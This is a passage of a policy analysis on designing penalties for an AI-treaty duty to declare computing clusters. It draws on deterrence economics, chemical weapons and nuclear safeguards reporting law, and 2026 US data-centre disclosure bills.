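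The fourth premise is doubtful for similar reasons. A cautious board might obey the law even if the expected penalty was somewhat smaller than the gain. Founders who think they are about to win a race to superhuman AI might accept almost any fine, or convince themselves that nobody will find the cluster. The authority can influence their behaviour only through how likely they think detection is, and their estimate may be quite different from the real probability.

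### Fines that a company cannot pay

No company can pay more than it owns, and a cluster's legal owner may own little. Suppose the illustrative firm puts its $4 billion cluster in a subsidiary that has borrowed $3 billion and owns nothing else. The subsidiary is worth $1 billion, so raising the fine above $1 billion has no effect on it. If the parent company keeps the gain and is not liable for the fine, the detection probability must be at least 40% to deter concealment.

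An implementing act can deal with this by making the parent liable too, or by requiring operators to deposit money or buy a guarantee before they switch on a large cluster. But the parent's wealth is also limited. At a detection probability of 2%, the illustrative firm would have to pay $20 billion, which many companies with $50 billion in sales could not raise. When the penalty needed for deterrence is more than a company can pay, the authority needs better detection or a sanction other than money.

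A larger fine can make up for a lower chance of detection only until it would take everything a company owns. This limits how far a state can rely on very large fines with very little enforcement. On paper, that combination is the cheapest way to reach a given expected penalty, because raising a statutory maximum costs the state almost nothing, while inspectors need salaries.

### Fines that work like prices

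A fine might even encourage the behaviour it is supposed to stop. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. In week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late, while the other four did not. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the researchers kept counting until week 20.

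The six centres each averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine, about 16 while it applied, and almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The other four centres averaged 10 at the beginning and about 8 at the end.

Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. The contract had not specified what would happen if they were late, and they may have worried that the centre would eventually exclude their child. Parents inferred from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge, and they still believed this after the fine ended. In the same way, a low published maximum penalty for undeclared clusters could reassure a company that had feared something worse.

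The experiment is limited as evidence about companies because the fine was small, the offence was mild and the parents knew that the teacher would notice. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a very large fine might well have stopped all late arrivals. The result also may not be robust. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues presented the same situation in an online survey for *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, and respondents who read about a fine expected to be late less often. They were only predicting what they would do, so the survey doesn't refute the original result, but it does make that result a weak reason to avoid fines.

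The legal scholar Robert Cooter's 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions* (summarised in the magazine *Regulation* in 1985 as *The Carrot and the Stick*) distinguishes a price, which is money people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Prices rise gradually as people do more of the activity, while a sanction makes the cost jump as soon as somebody breaks the rule. A price usually depends on the harm done and not on the person's state of mind, but sanctions are usually heavier for deliberate violations.

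Cooter recommends prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know what behaviour they want but can't measure the harm. A duty to declare clusters calls for sanctions. The fine should therefore jump well above the company's gain when an omission is deliberate, and paying it should not entitle the company to keep the cluster undeclared. If it did, the illustrative firm could budget $50 million a year for the fine and continue concealing the cluster.

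He also argues that once a penalty is more than large enough to deter most people, they respond more to changes in what the law prohibits than to moderate changes in the penalty. A company facing a $6 billion penalty would then try to stay just below the threshold, perhaps by splitting its chips between sites, so higher penalties make a clear definition of a cluster more important.

### Penalties that officials hesitate to impose

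In the formula, p and F are independent, but a very high penalty can make punishment less likely. Judges may demand stronger proof before they bankrupt a large employer, and officials may settle for a fraction of the maximum. Suppose an authority succeeds in one in ten cases when the penalty is $3 billion, but only one in 25 when it is $6 billion. Doubling the penalty would then reduce the expected penalty from $300 million to $240 million.

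Some of this reluctance is justified, since a university could miscount its broken chips, or a company could honestly believe that two connected halls were separate clusters. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) examines how to discourage people from gaming a decision system when some accusations are false. It assumes that detection costs money and that the harm to wrongly accused people grows faster than the penalty. A private firm running the system would then choose the heaviest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible, because it does not count that harm.

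In the model, the best penalty for society can be below the maximum, and its size then does not depend on how much people gain by cheating. If the gain rises, it is better to raise the probability of detection than the penalty. Suppose the best penalty for hiding a cluster were $1.6 billion. The authority would need a 25% chance of detection to deter a gain of $400 million and a 50% chance to deter a gain of $800 million. If the gain rose above $1.6 billion, even certain detection would not be enough, and the penalty would have to rise.

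Legislatures can reduce the reluctance by reserving the highest penalties for wilful violations and telling officials how to calculate the amount. An official who applies a published formula to a company that knowingly hid a $4 billion cluster has less to justify than one who picks a figure from a wide range.

### Small and large omissions

If every omission carries the same high penalty, a company that has decided to hide 1,000 of its 128,000 chips may as well hide them all. A flat penalty gives someone who is already breaking the law no reason to avoid a worse offense. The economist George Stigler called this missing incentive "marginal deterrence" in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970).

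The formula gives larger penalties for larger clusters if the gain from concealment grows with the number of chips. The firm in the example gains $3,125 per chip, so at a detection probability of 10% the penalty should be $31,250 per chip, roughly what each chip cost. But small clusters may be harder to find. If the detection probability is 2% for 1,000 chips and 25% for 128,000, the formula gives a penalty of $156 million for the small cluster and $1.6 billion for the large one. The total penalty is still higher for the large cluster, but the penalty per chip is more than 12 times higher for the small one.

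The penalty should also grow the longer a cluster stays hidden, so that a company that has already hidden one for a month can always save money by declaring it now rather than later. A penalty that reaches its maximum on the first day removes that incentive.

### Evidence on whether corporate fines deter

Researchers have tested the deterrent effect of corporate penalties many times, but the results are weak and inconsistent. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies. The studies ranged from surveys about hypothetical offences to analyses of official records, and covered many kinds of violation, including pollution, price-fixing and unsafe workplaces. The table shows the average company-level results from studies that compared firms at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending.

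| Intervention | Measure of effect | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
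| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several interventions together | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.083 means that differences in punishment explained less than 1% of the variation in offending, and the interval includes zero. The two effects from studies that followed companies over time averaged −0.053, which would mean slightly more offending after punishment, but this could also be chance. Inspections and other regulatory policies had a large effect in one set of studies and none in the other. Only combining several interventions had a consistent, though small, effect.

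Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 average effects across individuals, companies and geographic areas. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies. Older studies and those with weaker methods tended to find stronger effects, so the averages may overstate deterrence. But authorities punish the worst offenders most, so a simple comparison can make punishment look useless even if it works.

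*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 effects from 58 studies and reached similar conclusions. Regulatory policy was the only single intervention that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of interventions worked more consistently, and the paper recommends regular inspections together with cooperation or education. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which rates research reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in this one.

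Some of the same researchers (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) later used the data in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* to argue that pooling studies is problematic when the subject is as loosely defined as corporate crime. An average that combines price-fixing with factory accidents may not be a good guide to either, let alone to failures to declare computing clusters.

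None of these averages measures the effect of a fine of G/p. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection, and that fines are often smaller than the harm. If those fines were also smaller than G/p, the formula would predict the weak results that researchers found. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a $4 billion penalty would make the illustrative firm declare its cluster. It does give the legislature a reason to pay for inspectors as well as raise the maximum fine, since penalties alone have been less effective.

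## Fixed penalties in chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards law

The closest precedent for a duty to declare computing clusters is in chemical weapons law. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, private plants declare certain chemicals to their own government, which declares them to an international inspectorate. In the United States, the civil penalty for a missing declaration is less than $10,000, and there is no well-known case of a company having to pay it. Either small fixed penalties are enough to make chemical companies file declarations, or the authorities have not noticed the missing ones.

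### From the plant to the inspectors

The convention took effect in 1997, and 193 states have ratified it. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses, so the treaty sorts them into three lists, called schedules, each with its own rules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while factories often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Plants that produce a lot of ordinary organic chemicals have to declare those as well.

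An American plant sends its declaration to BIS, which checks it and passes it to the State Department. The State Department forwards it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit some of the declared plants. BIS describes this process in its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, which it wrote in 2025 to justify the paperwork.

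Some of the filing rules would also be useful for clusters. A company that wants to make more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year must declare the plant 200 days before production starts. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals must file if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years. A similar look-back rule for chips would catch a company that assembled a large cluster just after one filing date and took it apart before the next.

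Britain goes further and collects figures from organisations below the thresholds. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 253 organisations supplied such figures in 2025, while 66 declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals and nine declared Schedule 2 activities. If chip owners also had to report holdings below the threshold, a company could not escape the register by dividing its chips between several small sites.

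### The American penalties

Congress passed the implementing act in 1998, and it appears in the U.S. Code under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The act forbids anyone to "willfully" fail to submit a required report, and treats this as a record-keeping violation, like failing to keep files or to let officials copy them. The maximum civil penalty is $5,000 for each record-keeping violation. The maximum for refusing or obstructing an inspection is $25,000, and each day of refusal counts as a new violation.

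The act does not count each day a report is missing as a separate violation, so once a plant misses a deadline, its penalty does not increase unless it also misses the next one.

The government has since raised both maximums for inflation, and they are now $9,624 for a missing report and $48,119 for each day of a refused inspection, according to the online federal regulations (eCFR, *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1999). Agencies normally adjust such sums every January, but the White House budget director told them to keep the 2025 figures for 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing price data for October 2025 (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026). BIS's own chapter of the regulations, *Enforcement*, still listed the original $5,000 and $25,000 in April 2026, so a company that relied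 on it would underestimate the penalties by almost half.

The size of the penalty also depends on which statute Congress or the agency uses. Anyone importing a Schedule 1 chemical must notify BIS 45 days in advance, but that rule is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law. The maximum penalty under that law is at least $377,700 per violation, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024). Importing without notice can therefore cost 39 times as much as failing to file an annual declaration, although both reports go to the same bureau and serve the same treaty.

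### From investigation to penalty

BIS investigates suspected violations but cannot impose the penalty itself. It may first write to the company that it intends to bring charges, enclose a draft of the formal notice, and allow time to negotiate a settlement. If they don't settle, BIS asks the State Department to issue the notice. The company then has 15 business days to request a hearing. If it misses that deadline, the penalty becomes final and the company cannot appeal.

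An administrative law judge, an official within the executive branch, hears the case. Companies have challenged the power of such judges on constitutional grounds. BIS's lawyers have to show only that the violation more likely than not happened. The judge sets the amount by considering how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, its past violations, whether it had a compliance programme and what it can afford. None of these factors can raise the penalty above the maximum of $9,624, which is the same for a company with $50 billion in sales as for a small chemical plant.

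The State Department can change or cancel the judge's decision, and the company can then take the case to a federal appeals court. A fully contested case would probably cost the government more in staff time than it could recover, so a very low maximum penalty can discourage officials from bringing cases, just as a very high one can.

If a company disobeys the judge's order to produce documents, the judge may treat the disputed facts as established. This rule would be valuable in a dispute about clusters, because a company that refused to hand over its purchase records could lose the argument about how many chips it had. The rule applies only after a case has begun, so the authority would still need enough evidence to bring one.

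### Criminal fines and court orders

Knowingly breaking the reporting rules is also a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison, a fine under the general criminal code, or both. BIS notes, in connection with illegal imports, that the code allows a fine based on the gain or loss from an offence. The limit is twice the gain, even for lesser offences.

The criminal fine for the illustrative firm, which gains $400 million by hiding its cluster, could therefore reach $800 million. That would deter the firm if the probability of detection was at least 50%. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the firm acted knowingly, and reliably estimate its gain.

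Congress seems to have worried more about leaks than about missing declarations. An official who wilfully discloses a company's confidential declaration faces up to five years in prison, while the maximum for deliberately failing to declare a plant is one year.

The government can also ask a federal court to make a company file. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1998) lets district courts stop violations and compel any action that the act or the convention requires. A company that ignored such an order would be in contempt of court, and judges can impose fines that grow until it obeys. For a company already under suspicion, this threat could matter much more than a $9,624 penalty, but it doesn't help with clusters that the authority doesn't know about.

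### A prosecution in Britain

Failing to make a required declaration is a crime in Britain, and the only widely reported penalty for it may be from a British case. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Directors prosecuted under Chemical Weapons Act* (2008) describes how the company Organic Intermediates made more than a tonne of a controlled chemical used to make antihistamines and failed to tell the government. Prosecutors could not charge the company because it had gone into liquidation in 2004. They charged two of its directors instead, because the act makes directors liable for offences that result from their neglect.

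Simon Knowles contested the case. Magistrates in Liverpool found him guilty of three offences, fined him £4,000 and ordered him to pay £6,000 towards the prosecution's costs. Colin Stott pleaded guilty at the earliest opportunity and had to pay a £2,750 fine and £2,000 in costs. The business minister, Malcolm Wicks, said that it was the first prosecution under the act and that about 400 firms routinely complied.

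The British penalties were about as small as the American ones, but the British law applies more widely. A director who never checked what the company had to declare can be guilty of neglect, whereas the American act requires a wilful failure. Liability also continued after the company ceased to exist, which would matter if a parent wound up the subsidiary that owned an undeclared cluster.

It is hard to tell whether the case frightened other companies into filing. Between 2009 and 2013, the number of British organisations declaring Schedule 2 activities rose from 12 to 19, while the number declaring ordinary organic chemicals fell from 111 to 93, so changes in the industry could explain both figures. The government's report on 2025 mentions no enforcement action and says every site the OPCW inspected that year gave "first-class co-operation".

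### The nuclear version

Nuclear safeguards law imposes a similar duty. Many states have signed an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The protocol gives the agency more information about nuclear work and access to more places. Congress passed an implementing act in 2006, and BIS issued rules for companies in 2008.

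The nuclear safeguards rules, in eCFR's *Enforcement* (2008), follow the chemical weapons rules almost clause by clause. They prohibit wilfully failing to report or to admit inspectors, and they also give a company that receives a notice 15 business days to request a hearing before an administrative judge. But the maximum prison sentence is five years, and BIS can issue the notice without going through the State Department. The act also sets the same maximum penalty for a missing report as for a day of refused access, originally $25,000 and now $39,106 after inflation adjustments.

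There is no well-known case of a company being penalized for a missing report under these rules either. That is weak evidence that companies have complied, because hearings are closed to the public unless the judge decides otherwise.

### The caps applied to an AI company

The firm in this example hides its cluster for a year and so misses four quarterly declarations. The table shows the maximum civil penalty under each law for those four missed declarations and, for comparison, for a firm that keeps inspectors out for 365 days.

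| Law | Maximum per missing report | Four missing reports | Maximum per day of refused access | 365 days of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, original sums | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $9.1 million |
| Chemical weapons, current sums | $9,624 | $38,496 | $48,119 | $17.6 million |
| Nuclear, original sums | $25,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $9.1 million |
| Nuclear, current sums | $39,106 | $156,424 | $39,106 | $14.3 million |

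At the current chemical weapons rate, the firm would owe $38,496, a little more than the price of one H100. Hiding the cluster earns the firm that much about every 51 minutes. If the probability of detection were 10%, deterring the firm would take a $4 billion penalty, or $1 billion per missing report, which is roughly 100,000 times the current maximum.

The penalties are also heavier for the wrong firm. A firm that declares its cluster and then keeps inspectors out for a year faces up to $17.6 million, 456 times as much as one that never declares. The undeclared firm would not face routine inspections, because inspectors choose from the declared sites. The nuclear rules narrow the gap by setting the same maximum for both violations, but the maximum penalty for refusing access for a year is still 91 times that for missing four reports, because only the penalty for refusal accrues daily.

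A maximum penalty of about $10,000 might be appropriate for the laboratory that miscounted its broken chips, but it would have almost no effect on a technology company.

### Why low penalties may have been enough

Chemical companies gain very little by failing to declare. BIS's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) puts the time for each response at between ten minutes and 12 hours. A typical declaration of ordinary organic chemicals takes 5.3 hours, or about $300 at the hourly rate BIS uses. An inspection costs a plant $11,928 on average, but BIS counted only 21 inspections for 675 filings, so the average inspection cost per filing is about $370. A plant with no secrets to protect therefore saves roughly $670 by not filing. A $9,624 penalty is enough to deter this if the probability of detection is 7%.

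At the same probability, the penalty for the illustrative firm would have to be $5.7 billion. The gain would be smaller under a treaty that only created a register and did not limit how companies used their chips, but secrecy about a $4 billion investment could still be worth many millions.

Chemical companies have secrets, and the authorities have tried to make it safe for them to declare. The convention requires inspectors to ask for as little confidential information as possible, and American officials help plants cover equipment unrelated to an inspection. At its hundredth industry inspection, BIS (2008) announced that no company had reported a loss of confidential information. A register of clusters would need at least as much protection, since a leak could reveal to competitors how much computing power a developer has and to thieves where it is. Good protection reduces what a company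 gains by hiding a cluster, and may be cheaper than trying to outweigh that gain with fines.

Routine inspections probably explain less than they seem to. They mainly check declarations that plants have already filed, so they deter false entries more than missing declarations. They are also infrequent. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) counted more than 640 American plant sites that had to file. At 21 inspections a year, the average site in a group of that size would be inspected about once every 30 years, though inspectors had visited every declared Schedule 2 site open to inspection by 2006. Inspections of declared clusters would have the same weakness, and international inspectors have missed some hidden weapons programmes altogether.

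BIS can look for missing declarations more directly by asking companies whether they are complying. A rule it added to its regulations (BIS, 2006) lets it contact any company, and those covered by the regulations must answer by the date in the letter. The bureau estimates that it sends about 50 such requests a year. Such requests could work better for chips than for chemicals, because few companies make advanced AI chips and an authority could use their sales records to identify and write to every large buyer. A company hiding a cluster would then have to lie in writing or ignore the letter, and either would make it much easier to prove that the omission was wilful.

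The industry has also cooperated. BIS tested its forms with nine companies before the rules took effect, set up a telephone line for questions, and had made 81 advisory visits to plants by February 2006. When head-office staff filled in declarations using sales figures instead of production figures, the companies had to correct them. BIS's review mentions no penalty in these cases.

Chemical companies had a commercial reason to cooperate. In its *Supporting Statement*, BIS warns that if the United States failed to make its declarations, trade restrictions could shut American companies out of the international chemicals market. An AI treaty could create a similar incentive by allowing chip sales only between countries that keep accurate registers. But a company that hides a cluster keeps the whole gain, while the rest of the industry shares the losses from any trade restrictions. An AI company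 might take that risk for $400 million, whereas a chemical company has little reason to take it for $670. Cooperation in the chemical industry may therefore depend on how little companies can gain by failing to declare.

US law also punishes the making or use of chemical weapons much more heavily than a failure to report. A person who makes or uses one in the United States can go to prison for any number of years, and can receive a life sentence or the death penalty if somebody dies. The $9,624 reporting penalty therefore only has to persuade lawful manufacturers to file their reports, not deter people who want to make nerve gas. Article IX of the draft AI treaty would likewise require states to punish forbidden research, but that punishment would not apply to a company that hid a cluster and used it for lawful work. It would also be hard to apply to a company that had used a hidden cluster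 for a banned training run, because the company could delete the files before inspectors arrived, whereas chemical production can leave residues that a laboratory can identify.

Low penalties may instead have failed, and some plants may never have declared. The lack of enforcement cases fits both explanations, because undiscovered violations don't appear in the record. Widespread deliberate concealment is unlikely because plants would gain little from it, but a plant could easily fail to file because nobody there knew it had to. This uncertainty matters less for chemicals, where most missing declarations would concern ordinary products, than it would for clusters, where one large undeclared cluster could give a company a decisive lead.

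Many countries were slow to pass any penalties. In February 2006, almost nine years after the convention took effect, only 35% of its member states had adopted all the laws and administrative measures it required, and 15% had not submitted even their first declaration. AI companies would have much more reason to exploit such gaps than chemical companies, which would not move a plant abroad to save a few hours of paperwork. An AI treaty could close the gaps by setting a minimum penalty for every implementing act and allowing chip exports only to countries that had passed such an act.

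## Per-violation and daily penalties in AI and data-centre reporting laws

Several bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 would fine data-centre operators for each day a report is missing, at rates from $20,000 to $1 million a day. Under American chemical weapons law, by contrast, the penalty for a missing report does not grow with the delay. Most of the 2026 bills would require reports on electricity and water rather than chips, but they would apply to many of the companies that own the largest clusters.

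### How a daily penalty works

A daily penalty is a rate multiplied by a number of days, so the law must specify when the count starts and stops. It can start the day after the missed deadline, or later, when the authority sends the company a notice. Some laws allow a correction period, during which the company can file without penalty. The count normally stops when the company complies. For example, a U.S. House of Representatives bill on clean power for data centres sets a penalty of up to $100,000 a day "until the violation is rectified".

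Daily penalties are well suited to cases where officials have learned of an undeclared cluster and written to its owner. At $1 million a day, each week of delay would cost the company $7 million, and it could stop the penalty by filing a form. It would gain little by waiting, since officials already know about the cluster. Judges use daily penalties against people who ignore court orders, and the European Commission can impose similar periodic payments on companies that withhold information.

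Daily penalties work less well while the cluster is still hidden. If the days are counted from the notice, a company can hide a cluster for a year, file as soon as the notice arrives and owe almost nothing. If they are counted from the deadline, the company owes money for the whole year, but the cost of coming forward rises every day. At $1 million a day, a company that declared a cluster after hiding it for 100 days would owe $100 million. If it stayed silent until day 365 and had a 10% chance of having to pay for the whole year, its expected penalty would be $36.5 million. From about day 37, declaring would cost more than that, so the company would have a reason to stay silent even if the cluster no longer earned it anything.

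A penalty that grows with time encourages early declaration only if the company thinks the authority will probably find the cluster, or if the law sets a much lower penalty for the days before a voluntary declaration.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced two of the bills in July 2026. One of them, S.5054, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), covers data centres that need at least 25 megawatts of power. That is enough for roughly 18,000 H100s if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Operators would have to report their electricity, water and backup power every year and file estimates for a new site 180 days before it opened.

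An operator that negligently failed to report would owe up to $50,000 a day, and one that knowingly failed to report, or knowingly filed a false or materially misleading report, would owe up to $100,000 a day. There is no correction period and no limit on the total. A company that deliberately opened a new site without reporting it would be 180 days late when the site began operating, and could owe $18 million by then.

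The law firm King & Spalding analysed both of Warner's bills in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The firm points out that S.5054 does not identify a federal agency to impose the penalties. States can choose to receive the reports and issue fines themselves, and some would probably be stricter than others. A company that wanted to hide a cluster could then build it in a lenient state.

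King & Spalding reads both penalty levels as covering misleading reports, but the bill's text includes such reports only in the higher one. Each operator files a single annual report for all its sites, so under that wording a company that carelessly left one out might owe nothing because it had still submitted a report. The maximum penalty only doubles between the levels, whereas in American bank-account law it rises steeply for wilful failures.

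Warner's other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. Releasing a model without doing so would carry a fine of at least $100,000 a day, enforced by the Attorney General. Developers would also have to enter their models in a public registry. This is the bill's closest equivalent to declaring a cluster, but the fine would not apply to it.

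Before bringing a case under S.5061, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to correct the violation. The developer could do so only by taking the model off the market and giving the NSA access. A law on clusters could copy this by requiring a company to switch off an undeclared cluster until inspectors had counted the chips. The company would then lose the use of the cluster while correcting the violation, so it would have less reason to hide the cluster until somebody noticed.

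S.5061's method of counting days is less suitable for clusters. The fine applies for each day a model is available without security guidance from the NSA, so a developer that handed over its model late would keep paying until the NSA issued the guidance. For clusters, the daily fine should stop when the company files a complete declaration, however long officials take to check it.

In February 2026, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*. It would impose penalties of at least $1 million a day on data centres that broke its rules against drawing power from the public grid. It would also require their owners to disclose land purchases and contracts with utilities, but it sets no penalty for failing to disclose them.

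Representative Eugene Vindman's bill, H.R. 10950, would require operators to disclose who owns each data centre and how much energy and water it uses. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, would collect and publish this information. Companies could owe up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). Because the penalty covers incomplete reports, a company that declared four sites and left out a fifth could still be fined.

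H.R. 9183, from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, is more lenient. The Senate version is S.4727, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026). The bill covers AI data centres above 50 megawatts, or about 36,000 H100s. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would enforce it, but would first have to ask an operator to correct a failure to report. It could impose a penalty only if no report arrived within six months of the due date, and would base the amount on the size of the unreported facilities and the length of the delay.

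Six months would be too long for a treaty register that states must update every 90 days, because a company could miss two updates without paying anything. But S.4727 deals well with companies that split up their chips, because it counts adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites as one data centre. The illustrative firm's 128,000 chips would need about 180 megawatts. If the firm spread them over eight sites of 22 or 23 megawatts each, no site would reach the threshold in S.5054, but S.4727 might count the eight as one large facility.

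U.S. Senator Richard Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (S.4213) would set a penalty of $20,000 a day for negligent failures to report, regardless of the operator's size. Officials would adjust the amount for inflation every three years. The bill has no higher rate for deliberate failures.

| Bill | Sites covered | Penalty for not reporting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
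| S.4213 (Durbin) | 25 megawatts or more | $20,000 a day | States with their own programme; elsewhere the EPA and the Departments of Energy and Agriculture |
| S.5054 (Warner) | 25 megawatts or more | Up to $50,000 a day if negligent, $100,000 if knowing | States that opt in; no federal agency specified |
| H.R. 10950 (Vindman) | Existing and proposed data centres | Up to $1 million a day | EIA collects the reports |
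| H.R. 9183 and S.4727 (Beyer, Barragán and Markey) | AI data centres above 50 megawatts | No fixed amount; possible after six months | EPA |

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9183 was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Vindman introduced H.R. 10950 only on October 29. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for S.5061.

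Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, which may help Barragán, who sits on one of the committees responsible for her bill. The Senate could still be an obstacle. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on data centres' electricity costs, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Senate Democrats blocked it.

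### Two earlier bills that covered clusters

The American bill closest to a cluster register is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024. It would have required anyone who owned a data centre capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report it to a new office in the Department of Commerce. The head of the office would have fined owners who failed to comply up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to order them to report. The government would not have had to prove negligence or knowledge. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

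The report would have contained only the facility's location and its owner's name. A company could have complied fully without disclosing how many chips it had, so the register would not have been detailed enough for a treaty that limits computing power.

California came closer to passing a law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, also defined a computing cluster by a capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Operators would have had to check customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, but would not have had to declare the cluster. The final version allowed a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The illustrative firm earns $10 million from concealment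 in just over nine days. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Penalties already in law

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which places similar duties on developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature had originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

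Per-violation and daily penalties of similar amounts can lead to very different totals. If a company missed four quarterly declarations and each counted as one violation, it would owe up to $4 million at California's rate and up to $10 million at New York's. A penalty of $1 million a day would reach $10 million in ten days.

Companies that ignore the federal government's compulsory energy surveys already face a daily penalty, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $10,000. The penalty has not applied to the EIA's pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington and the area around Northern Virginia, because those were voluntary. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), participating companies had to report on only one of their sites. The agency planned to finish the pilots by the end of September 2026 and then conduct a compulsory survey, which would make some American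 data centres subject to the daily penalty under existing law.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 applies to much smaller data centres. Those with a capacity of 300 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100s, have to report energy data. The act's fines go up to €100,000, or €50,000 for lesser breaches, which would hardly affect a company with $50 billion in sales. But Germany's general law on regulatory offences lets an authority exceed the maximum if necessary to make the fine larger than the offender's gain. A similar clause in an implementing act would let officials exceed an outdated maximum when a company had made a large profit from its offence, provided they could estimate the profit.

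### A year of silence by a large company

The example firm hides its cluster for 365 days. The table shows the most it could owe at each daily rate if the days were counted from the deadline.

| Daily rate | Total for 365 days | Share of the $400 million gain | Expected penalty at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $7.3 million | 2% | $730,000 |
| $50,000 | $18.25 million | 5% | $1.8 million |
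| $100,000 | $36.5 million | 9% | $3.65 million |
| $1 million | $365 million | 91% | $36.5 million |

All of these totals are smaller than the gain. Even at $1 million a day, and even if the authority was certain to find the cluster, the firm would profit by $35 million. The daily penalty needed to deter the firm would be above $1.1 million if detection was certain, about $11 million if the chance of detection was 10%, and about $55 million if it was 2%.

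These are also maximums, and officials may settle for less.

A daily penalty with no upper limit does not deter a company if it is smaller than the company's daily gain from concealment, because the gain grows along with the penalty. The firm earns about $1.1 million a day from concealment. At a penalty of $1 million a day, hiding the cluster for ten years would bring in $4 billion and cost $3.65 billion, leaving the firm $350 million ahead.

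An uncapped daily penalty helps more if most of the gain comes early. Suppose the firm used the cluster for one secret training run, earned the whole $400 million within three months, and still did not declare the cluster afterwards. A penalty of $1 million a day would exceed the gain after 400 days if detection were certain. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would take 4,000 days, or almost 11 years, to exceed it. The American government generally has five years to bring a civil penalty case, so it could charge for about 1,826 days, or $1.8 billion, which is less than the $4 billion needed to deter the firm.

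A company could dismantle its cluster after a training run and argue that it had nothing left to declare. An implementing act should therefore keep counting days of violation until the company files the missing declaration, whether or not the cluster still exists.

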